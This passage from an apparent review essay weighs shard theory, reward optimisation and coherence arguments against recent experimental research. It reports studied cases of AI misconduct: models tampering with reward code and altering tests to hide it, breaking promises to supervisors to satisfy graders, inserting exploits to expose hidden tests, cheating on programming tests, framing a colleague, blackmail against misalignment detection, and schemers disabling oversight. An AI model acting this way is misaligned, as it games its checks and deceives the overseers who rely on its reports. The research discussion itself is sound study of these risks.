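In the later essay, Turner also says that researchers have no reliable way to test why an AI took a particular action, because different motives can produce identical behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward in itself. Turner says that in 2022 he argued against only the last of these possibilities. Yet an agent that reliably gives up the task for the reward meets his definition from that year, whatever its motive.

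Part of the tension disappears if "identical behaviour" means identical behaviour so far. An agent that seeks reward as a means to power will stop once reward no longer brings power, while an agent that values reward in itself will continue. Their different motives would therefore lead them to act differently in some situation. But if Turner means that two systems could act alike on every possible input and still value different things, he is making a claim about their internals as well as their behaviour.

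A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023), a reply to Turner, had already separated the claim that an AI will not explicitly value reward from the claim that it will not even act as though it were maximising reward. "Reward" can also mean either the function that the developers wrote or the number that the AI receives. The commenter took Turner's main claim to be that AI systems will not act as though they were maximising the number, however capable they become. On this reading, Turner probably also believes, as a secondary claim, that they will not explicitly value the function. The main claim is then about behaviour and the secondary claim is about what the systems value internally, so evidence could support either without the other.

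Violet Hour, another commenter, proposed a way to tell pursuit of a goal from habit, using the example of two drug addicts. One saves up to travel to a place where he is slightly more likely to find drugs. The other keeps messaging his dealer, although he is almost certain that the dealer has none, because messaging used to work. The first addict has a goal that produces new plans in new circumstances, so it helps to think of him as optimising for drugs. The second is only repeating an old behaviour, and knowing that he "wants drugs" does not help us predict it. Violet Hour then considers an AI that believes that it is no longer in training and that reward exists only in training. Its old habits could continue, but it would have no reward to pursue, unless it acted on the small chance that it was still in training.

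This test is behavioural, since it depends on what each addict does in unfamiliar circumstances. But it does not distinguish shards from other mechanisms. Once the baby's juice shard is more than a reflex, the baby can find juice in a new place, much as the traveller finds drugs. An addict's ingenuity also would not show whether he wants the drug or the reward it releases. To find out, we would have to offer him one without the other, which is the choice in Turner's definition.

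### Experiments on tampering and selection

Turner's main evidence is an experiment that Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a version of the language model Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Turner says that it modified the reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 in 32,768, and in 7 of those the model also altered tests in a way that would hide the change. Even the higher count is only about 0.14 per cent of trials, and the model's training had encouraged it to cheat, so the result supports Turner. But the experiment measures only tampering with code, which is one form of reward optimisation, and Turner acknowledges that no experiment had tested the others. Later models have also had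 much more reinforcement learning.

A theoretical model from December 2025 helps to explain why such evidence is hard to interpret. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their approach is to ask which patterns of thought would cause an AI to act, during training, in the way that best preserves those same patterns. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

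- fitness-seekers, which aim at reward or at influence after training for its own sake;
- schemers, which seek such influence because it will help them to achieve some other long-term goal;
- kludges, which pursue a collection of things that happened to go with reward in training, such as passing tests or pleasing the user.

If one behavior in training gives a system the best chance of being selected, all three motives lead to it. Systems with any of these motives would cheat when cheating helped them get selected, but they would act differently after training. A schemer might try to disable oversight, for example, while a kludge would be unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training. The follow-up also objects that people who see AI systems cheat often fail to ask which motive is responsible.

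Kludges resemble what shard theory predicts, so the model supports Turner's point that selection for reward is also selection for whatever accompanies it. But the model gives no reason to expect kludges rather than the other two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is a natural goal for a trained system because it is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means to ends. It adds that the same assumptions make several related goals plausible. Turner's definition would not cover all of them, because a system that wanted influence after training would give up a task for reward only if it expected the reward to help preserve that influence. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, and that this might be the dominant influence.

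### Measuring deference to the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI report the experiment that comes closest to testing Turner's prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They tested whether language models do what they believe their grader (the automated process that scores their output) rewards, even when they believe that users or developers want something else.

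To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents taught one copy that graders prefer one style of code and users another, and taught a second copy the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code. If each copy writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents had to give graders and users different preferences because a model that aimed only to please users might otherwise treat whatever graders reward as a sign of what users like.

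The researchers first tried the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model they started from, which already favoured the grader.

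They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, though in some sets the growth was uncertain. The balance between the two sides changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership, or either group against an invented European law.

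In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

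The 87 per cent figure is not evidence of a reward optimiser, because in that condition the grader was supposed to reward finishing the task, so the model did not have to choose between the task and the reward. The other condition is closer to Turner's choice. The late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished, and it usually kept its promise at the expense of the task. But there are other reasons to keep a promise, and the researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both versions of the model more honest in general. Before reading any of these documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition.

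Højmark and colleagues also show a transcript that matches Turner's definition almost exactly. A user asked for an odd number, but the model could see a note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It chose to satisfy the grader, gaining reward without completing the task. However, the researchers say they picked the transcript to illustrate the behaviour, so it does not show that the model reliably makes such choices. None of these results meets the conditions of Turner's forecast, which also require an attempt to influence the reward signal.

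Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking differently from Turner. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process and acts on its beliefs about them. A lookup table that always gave up the task for the reward would be a reward optimiser by Turner's definition but not a reward-seeker by theirs. A model that used its beliefs about the grader only to choose between two styles of code would be a reward-seeker to some degree but not a reward optimiser. Their method suits their definition because they alter the network itself as well as observing its behaviour.

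They also cite more direct evidence about internals. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently when they are easy to cheat in. Weakening its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. That representation therefore affected what the model did, but this does not show that the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake. They also cite a behavioural example from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The model might have wanted a high score, wanted to finish the task as the tests defined it, or acted out of habits that had been rewarded in training.

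Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking may depend on context. In ordinary conversation, a model might rely on its sense of what pleases users, and it might think about graders only when a task resembles the programming exercises it trained on. If so, shard theory could be right about the mechanism even where Turner's prediction about behaviour is wrong. If reinforcement strengthens a concern with the grader during programming tasks, and similar tasks later trigger it, that concern fits the definition of a shard. Turner thought no such shard would become dominant, mainly because systems would learn about reward too late, but he no longer makes that argument about language models.

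## Shard theory's predictions about training history and context

Turner's original argument about reward depended on the order in which a system learns things, and shard theorists make a similar claim about values in general. Early rewards build shards, those shards influence the agent's later actions, and those actions affect which rewards and updates it receives. Thesis 6 on Chan's list is that an agent's final values therefore depend heavily on the path of its training. Thesis 7 is that developers can exploit this by choosing the order and timing of rewards to produce the values they want.

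The same reward function can lead to different results depending on which action an agent tries first. Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left door, which always gives a reward of 1, and a right door, which always gives 10. It keeps an estimate of each door's reward, starting at −1 for both, and always takes the door with the higher estimate. If it tries the left door first, it learns that the reward there is higher than −1 and never tries the right door. Chan gives an example of this kind and regards some path dependence as uncontroversial. Shard theory predicts a large amount of it under almost all current reinforcement-learning methods, including most policy-gradient methods.

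Some shard theorists add that a network's architecture has little effect on the values it acquires. They would expect a large transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a large convolutional network (common in image recognition) to acquire similar values if trained on the same data in the same order.

### A test with the reward held fixed

Theses 6 and 7 are training claims, but we can test them by looking at behaviour. Return to the maze in which the goal is always the only red object. Suppose developers train 20 agents on the same set of mazes with the same reward. Ten agents meet the mazes in one order and ten in another, and each has its own random seed, which determines its starting weights and other chance elements of training. The developers then put all 20 in new mazes where the red object is not the goal. Three results are especially informative:

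- All 20 agents head for the same thing, so neither order nor chance made a difference.
- In each group, about half head for the goal and half for the red object. Behaviour depends on the path of training, but choosing the order gave the developers no control over it.
- One group heads for the goal and the other for the red object, so the developers can steer the agents by choosing the order.

A strong convergence view predicts that all 20 agents will act alike, perhaps because training may favour simple solutions, so that runs with different accidents still end in the simplest policy that earns the reward. Thesis 6 predicts substantial differences between agents, whether or not anyone can control them. Thesis 7 holds only if the chosen order makes more difference than the seeds do. The two theses are in some tension, since the more an agent's values depend on accidents, the harder they are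 to shape reliably.

Path dependence can also affect a network's internals without affecting its behaviour. Chan mentions small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) and compute the sums using waves of a few frequencies. In four runs with the same data and settings, three networks used four main frequencies and one used three, and the frequencies also varied between runs. If "values" means whatever goes on inside a system, such differences could count as path dependence, but the maze test would not detect them.

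Convergence is also different from coherence. Twenty training runs could produce 20 agents that each maximise a single utility function, but a different one for each agent. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept thesis 6, and might even cite it as a reason to expect goals that nobody intended. They could not easily accept thesis 7, because developers who can reliably choose a system's values have much less reason to fear unintended ones.

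### Whether broad training removes the differences

Chan applies his argument about broad training here too, and expects such training to select against values that a network acquires by accident. Some agents settle on the first source of reward they find, like the one with the two doors, and he thinks existing methods will mostly fix this problem. Developers can train a network on large amounts of data before reinforcement learning, have it imitate people, or reward it for exploring. He makes an exception for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to keep goals that its developers would otherwise remove. Training does not select against those goals, because the system earns full reward.

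Turner again answers that training can strengthen only what an agent tries. As the agent settles into habits that earn reward, it may try alternatives less and less often. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of trying some strategy in its first episode. If that chance stayed the same, the agent would almost certainly try the strategy within 500 episodes. If the chance fell by a tenth after each episode, the agent would have less than a 10 per cent chance of ever trying it, however long training lasted. Turner adds that an agent in the real world cannot try everything, because it would soon destroy itself, and that a capable agent might be able to interfere with its own training.

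This answer works best for strategies that an agent rarely stumbles on. It is weaker for a quirk that lowers reward in everyday situations, because an occasional departure from habit is enough for training to correct it. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with a very wide repertoire learned from human text. But when two values lead to the same actions in every training task, broad exploration cannot distinguish them, so Chan's argument gives no reason to expect training runs to agree.

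### Runs that differ only by chance

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final component. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the kind used in training. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to catch models that merely check for shared words. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on one type, which required the model to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

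McCoy and colleagues also found a fair amount of convergence, since the copies performed reasonably consistently on five of the six main categories of trick sentence. A follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), compared the copies that had learned some grammar with those that relied on shared words. The two groups seem to build similar features in their early layers and differ only in the final ones. These results support the general point that a training objective does not determine what a network learns. They do not support shard theory in particular, because the training used correct labels rather than rewards, and a misleading rule about shared words is not a value.

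Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, used invented documents to teach open models ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded the models for passing tests that they could pass by cheating. Olmo-7B, a small model, learned to cheat in both of its training runs. In a separate test, it could expand its role at a trading firm by framing a colleague for misconduct. The model from one run did so 65 per cent of the time, and the model from the other did so 39 per cent of the time.

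Two runs are too few to show how much chance matters, and a believer in convergence could point out that the runs look more alike on a broader measure. Their misalignment rates averaged 12.8 and 10.0 per cent over six tests. For the larger Olmo-32B, the averages were 6.3 and 5.7 per cent. Across their experiments, Golechha and colleagues found that models learned to cheat much more consistently than they became misaligned. We would expect this if reward constrains behaviour in training more tightly than behaviour elsewhere, as shard theorists and many of their critics already believe.

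The evidence supports the claim that architecture matters little less well. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 100 copies of each of six types of network, all trained on examples that fitted two different rules. Copies of some types consistently learned the same rule, while copies of other types split between the two. More recently, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that a tendency to cheat carries over from one programming problem to another much more readily in the GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 models. That comparison is weaker evidence about architecture because the two families had also been trained differently before the experiment, so the difference could even be a case of path dependence.

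### The same answers under different instructions

In 2025 researchers began to vary the context of training deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, written entirely in capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model replied in English, though it still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later replied in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

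Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The update rule makes this plausible. In a policy that turns scores into probabilities by the usual exponential rule, training on a response raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the response's probability before the update. Learning from example answers follows the same rule as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for each example. If a Spanish reply has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction would therefore remove about 95 per cent of the push towards Spanish, while the push towards capitals would remain.

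The method also worked on emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned when it learned to write insecure code, but much less so when every training example included an instruction describing it as a malicious, evil assistant, though it still wrote insecure code. A control instruction that mentioned writing code but not any flaw in it gave no protection. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues compared many instructions and found that those that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings.

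One of the experiments by Tan and colleagues concerns training history more directly. They first taught a small model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that relied on these associations could then protect the model against picking up the corresponding habit in later training, but they did not protect a model that hadn't been taught the associations. The effect of the later training thus depended on what the model had already learned, which is path dependence. However, Tan and colleagues compared models with and without the earlier training, not models given the same training in different orders.

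None of these experiments used rewards, so they test a related claim rather than shard theory itself. They show that two models trained on the same answers can generalise differently because they learned those answers in different contexts. This result is compatible with any theory in which networks learn responses to situations.

Shard theory better fits what happens to the suppressed behaviour afterwards. It holds that reinforced computations become active in situations like those that shaped them. If inoculation had erased the behaviour, no instruction should easily bring it back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained with instructions that contained an invented marker for a quarantined environment. Under an ordinary instruction, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on familiar kinds of question and 0.17 on unfamiliar ones. When the instruction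 mentioned quarantine, the scores rose to 0.51 and 0.37. Mentions of a simulation or a sandbox also raised them, but by less. Even an instruction that negated the original one often brought the behaviour back, though the strength of such effects varied widely between seeds.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looks at the model's internal state just before it answers. The prompts that best revived a suppressed behaviour put the model into a state similar to the one it had been in during training. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is close to what *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* had proposed about when shards become active, and it fits shard theory more closely than the other evidence in this area. But it is a correlation in two sizes of one model family, and it doesn't show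 that a separable part of the network produces the behaviour, since a single large circuit could also respond more strongly to familiar internal states.

### The same cheating with different histories

Testing the claim about rewards requires experiments that use reinforcement learning. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning became misaligned more generally, and that telling them during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. In some runs the instructions added that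 "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior" in this setting.

The problems and the reward were the same with or without this addition, and the model learned to cheat in both cases. Jose and Stastny then gave it other opportunities to misbehave, such as using blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misalignment. Models that had learned to cheat without permission behaved worse than models that had never learned to cheat, while models that had permission scored about the same as those that had never learned. With five runs in each condition, this is good evidence that the reward function does not determine how a model generalises. However, the conditions are not exactly matched, because the model generates its own training examples, and a different instruction can change what it tries and how soon.

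The effect may not be robust. Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo-7B under six instructions and saw no clear benefit from permission to cheat. On two of their tests, models that had this permission showed the highest rates of misalignment. They used only one run per instruction, so the result could be due to chance. They also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting behaviour, and later experiments suggested that this penalty reduces emergent misalignment.

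Jose and Stastny then asked whether developers could prepare a model in advance, without controlling the later training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, held to this view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat for reward, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. A difference this clear would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

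Different documents gave the developers more control. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents saying that models which cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After training on these and then learning to cheat for reward, Llama gave many more consequence-based answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. The researchers suspect that it is easier to create a new association than to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from human text. Their documents in praise of cheating may even have strengthened that link.

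Both results support path dependence, because the same later rewards had different effects on models with different histories. The evidence for thesis 7 is mixed. The clear gap between the two groups of runs shows that something the developers chose outweighed the effects of chance, but in the case that mattered for safety it moved the model in the wrong direction. The experiments also varied documents and instructions, whereas thesis 7 is about the schedule of rewards. A direct test would be to train the model on the same tasks and rewards in different orders and check whether the developers could predict how its behaviour on new tasks would differ.

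The documents also show that a model's present answers are a poor guide to how it will react to further training. In principle, two systems could give the same output for every input today and still respond differently to the same update, because the update acts on their weights, which may differ. A prediction about a model's behaviour after further training can therefore depend on its internals.

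### Training on honest solutions

Shard theorists have claimed one recent experiment as a success. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner asked a model to solve programming problems under an instruction that encouraged cheating. They discarded every solution that cheated, removed the instruction, and trained GPT-4o on the remaining solutions. Although the final answers were all honest, GPT-4o cheated more after the training.

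The training examples included the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to the discussion in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the final set had only 146 examples, and Azarbal checked many of them by hand for hidden cheating. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning samples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and noticed that one of the tests was wrong in 20 per cent. It may thus have learned to think about the tests even though it solved the problems honestly in these examples. The effect also depended on how the model behaved before training. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version already cheated often, and the training made them cheat less. Still, every model cheated more after this training than after training on the same kind of answers with the original instruction left in place.

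Turner called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, and said this view had helped him predict the result. The prediction deserves some credit, because few people would have thought to run the experiment. It is weaker as support for shard theory, because the training imitated selected answers and gave no rewards. Other participants in the discussion argued that people already knew a model could learn good behaviour for bad reasons, or that thinking about how policy gradients work was enough to predict the result. One of them thought that arguing over novelty distracted from a more interesting question, which was how path-dependent reinforcement learning is.

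Another participant questioned whether the result concerned hidden computations. Training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely through whatever change most easily raises the probability of the words, which could involve a different computation from the one that first produced them. The objection is consistent with Turner's November 2022 correction to his account of policy gradients. If written reasoning counts as output, the experiment shows that training on one behaviour, thinking aloud about tests, encourages another, cheating on them. One participant proposed training on the final answers without the reasoning, and guessed that most of the extra cheating would then disappear.

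## What coherence arguments say about choices and preferences

Shard theorists make claims about behaviour and training as well as mechanism, so shard theory isn't confined to one level of description. Coherence arguments may still be confined to behaviour, because the usual one concludes only that an advanced agent's choices will look like a maximiser's. Whether that argument is purely behavioural depends on what it assumes about preferences. These assumptions are easiest to see in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

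### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
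- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X and otherwise Z is better than the same chance of Y and otherwise Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, but no other function does, so only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 0, 4 and 10, a coin flip between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to the middle outcome. Taking square roots changes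 the utilities to 0, 2 and about 3.2. The outcomes keep their order, but the coin flip's expected utility is now about 1.6, so an agent with these utilities would prefer the middle outcome to the coin flip.

The proof builds the utilities out of the agent's preferences. It assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity ensures that there is such a p, and independence lets us replace the outcome with its matching lottery wherever it appears. The resulting utilities summarise what the agent prefers, but not how it arrives at its preferences. The agent might multiply utilities by probabilities, consult a table, or add up the bids of shards with fixed weights.

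### Yudkowsky's argument from pointless losses

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from losses, which the theorem does not mention, and argues that anyone who avoids them must, in effect, have utilities and probabilities. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all three trades.

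The essay treats probabilities in the same way. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. They are offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They calculate an expected return of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.04 apples and accept, although they are certain to lose 0.2 apples.

A longer example adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If u is utility and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1 million) > 0.45 × u($5 million), which contradicts the second preference.

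Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch that selects either the certain $1 million (A) or the gamble on $5 million (B). The switch starts at A, and a coin flip decides whether the person gets the selected option or nothing. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to B, because a 45 per cent chance of $5 million looks better than a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the coin comes up in their favour, they pay another penny to move it back to A, so they have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started.

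Yudkowsky summarises the theorems this way: if you avoid a given kind of self-defeating behaviour, "we can view you as having coherence property Y". As with Robert's price for a life, this need not describe anything in your head. Yudkowsky calls his demonstrations informal and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. He adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that a powerful machine may look coherent to people because they can't spot its remaining lapses. These claims are all about behaviour, and some are only about behaviour that a human observer could recognise as a mistake.

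The essay does assume some things about what the agent wants. Alice has to prefer more fruit to less, and the man with the pizza has to care about his penny. Yudkowsky also considers someone who defends the Allais choices by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. He accepts that they may value it, and that this does not fit the formalism. But he doubts that a minute's comfort could be worth more than the millions at stake.

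### Shah's construction

In 2018 Rohin Shah showed how much depends on such views. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* takes any policy at all, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history of the world so far. It then defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises U, whatever its behaviour. A robot that constantly twitches is a maximiser in this sense, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can exploit either one, because neither loses utility by its own utility function.

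Shah concludes that we cannot infer dangerous behaviour from the fact that an agent maximises some utility function. People usually warn that a maximiser will gather resources and resist changes to its goals, but a twitching robot does neither. A slightly wrong utility function also need not lead to disaster. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, the error might be assigning 1 to a single history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe.

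He disputed only the inference from intelligence to goals. He set aside the separate argument that people are likely to build goal-directed systems because they want things done. He also said his expectations would change if an agent had an explicitly represented utility function, because such a function would have to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. That is a reason to care about an agent's internals, but it does not come from the coherence theorems.

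### World-states and trajectories

Shah's construction works because it lets utility depend on the entire history. Richard Ngo examined the alternative in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He pointed out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to hypothetical preferences at a single time, whereas predictions about AI concern a series of actual choices. Applying the axioms to such a series requires defining the outcomes, and Ngo compared two ways to do so.

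An outcome can be defined as a world-state, meaning the state of the universe at one instant. The value of a state is then its own fixed utility plus the expected value of acting as well as possible from there on, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. An outcome can also be defined as a world-trajectory, meaning the whole course of events. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, when it could have stayed where it was. Its choices are incoherent if the outcomes are the three states of being in each city, but they are coherent if the outcomes are trajectories, because the agent may like round trips.

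Yudkowsky's examples rely on something like world-states, but Ngo knew of no theorem that requires an agent to care about states rather than trajectories. Preferences over world-states also can't express some sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world that shows whether she succeeded. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

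An agent also never returns to quite the same state. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco older and with new memories. If those differences count, even the round trip is coherent over world-states. To rule it out, we have to group states by the features that people consider important, and the axioms don't require this. Ngo therefore proposed dropping formal coherence as a way to predict real behaviour and using the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness instead. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

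### Grace's appeal to what is inside

The discussion so far has treated coherence as something an observer reads into an agent's choices. Katja Grace objected to this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that coherence arguments constrain an agent's behaviour in combination with its internal features, namely its actual preferences and beliefs. An agent whose preferences conflict will tend to change if it can notice the conflict and act on it, even if an outsider could invent a utility function that its behaviour maximises.

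She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes but can't attend them. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to revise how it chooses.

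Grace gives a second example to show that such inner differences are real. Two couples sit in separate parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace also objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, while forecasts are about probability. A process that removes conflicts between preferences probably leaves an agent similar to the one it started with. Someone who will give anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. The resulting agent also wastes less effort, so on average it should pursue its aims more forcefully. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure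 toward coherence is, and notes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments may not apply to an agent that has nothing like preferences.

In the discussion of Grace's post, Ngo replied that her account of internal preferences was unfinished. She had suggested that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, and Ngo thought it left her open to Shah's original objection. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in a video game. Health points are related to health, but someone designing an artificial liver would learn little by trying to maximise them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a theorem showing that good doctors must act as if patients had health points would still be a great advance.

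Shah replied that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about reasonably simple things, but that this already assumes some goal-directedness. Grace proposed distinguishing an agent that weakly has goals, because outcomes sometimes affect its decisions, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments give some reason to expect weak goals to become strong ones, but that a different argument has to show that an intelligent system will have weak goals in the first place. Grace wrote up the result as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved of the summary.

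### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley granted that agents may care about simple things but attacked an earlier step in the argument, the claim that agents who fail to maximise expected utility must be open to pointless losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and its relatives are not about losses. "Dutch book" theorems, which are about bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

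Thornley thinks an agent can safely violate the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer it. If he still has no preference with the dollar added, he has a preferential gap, which means he regards neither option as better but doesn't regard them as equally good.

This seems to leave him open to a money pump, in which he swaps his egg for the album and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. His preferences allow both swaps, since he doesn't prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg minus a dollar, but they don't require him to accept the second. Thornley proposes a rule: having turned down an option, never choose anything worse than it. Under this rule, the man keeps the album. If he knows in advance which trades are coming, can reason backwards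 from the later ones and has transitive strict preferences, the rule never makes him choose against a preference, and so it protects him from every money pump for completeness.

Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* objected to the title because the cited theorems exist and are plainly about coherence of some kind. Another reader argued that when an agent doesn't mind which of two things it has, an exploiter can complete its preferences for it by making whichever swaps help to drain its money. This works on an agent that accepts every swap it has no preference against, but an agent following Thornley's rule refuses some of those swaps.

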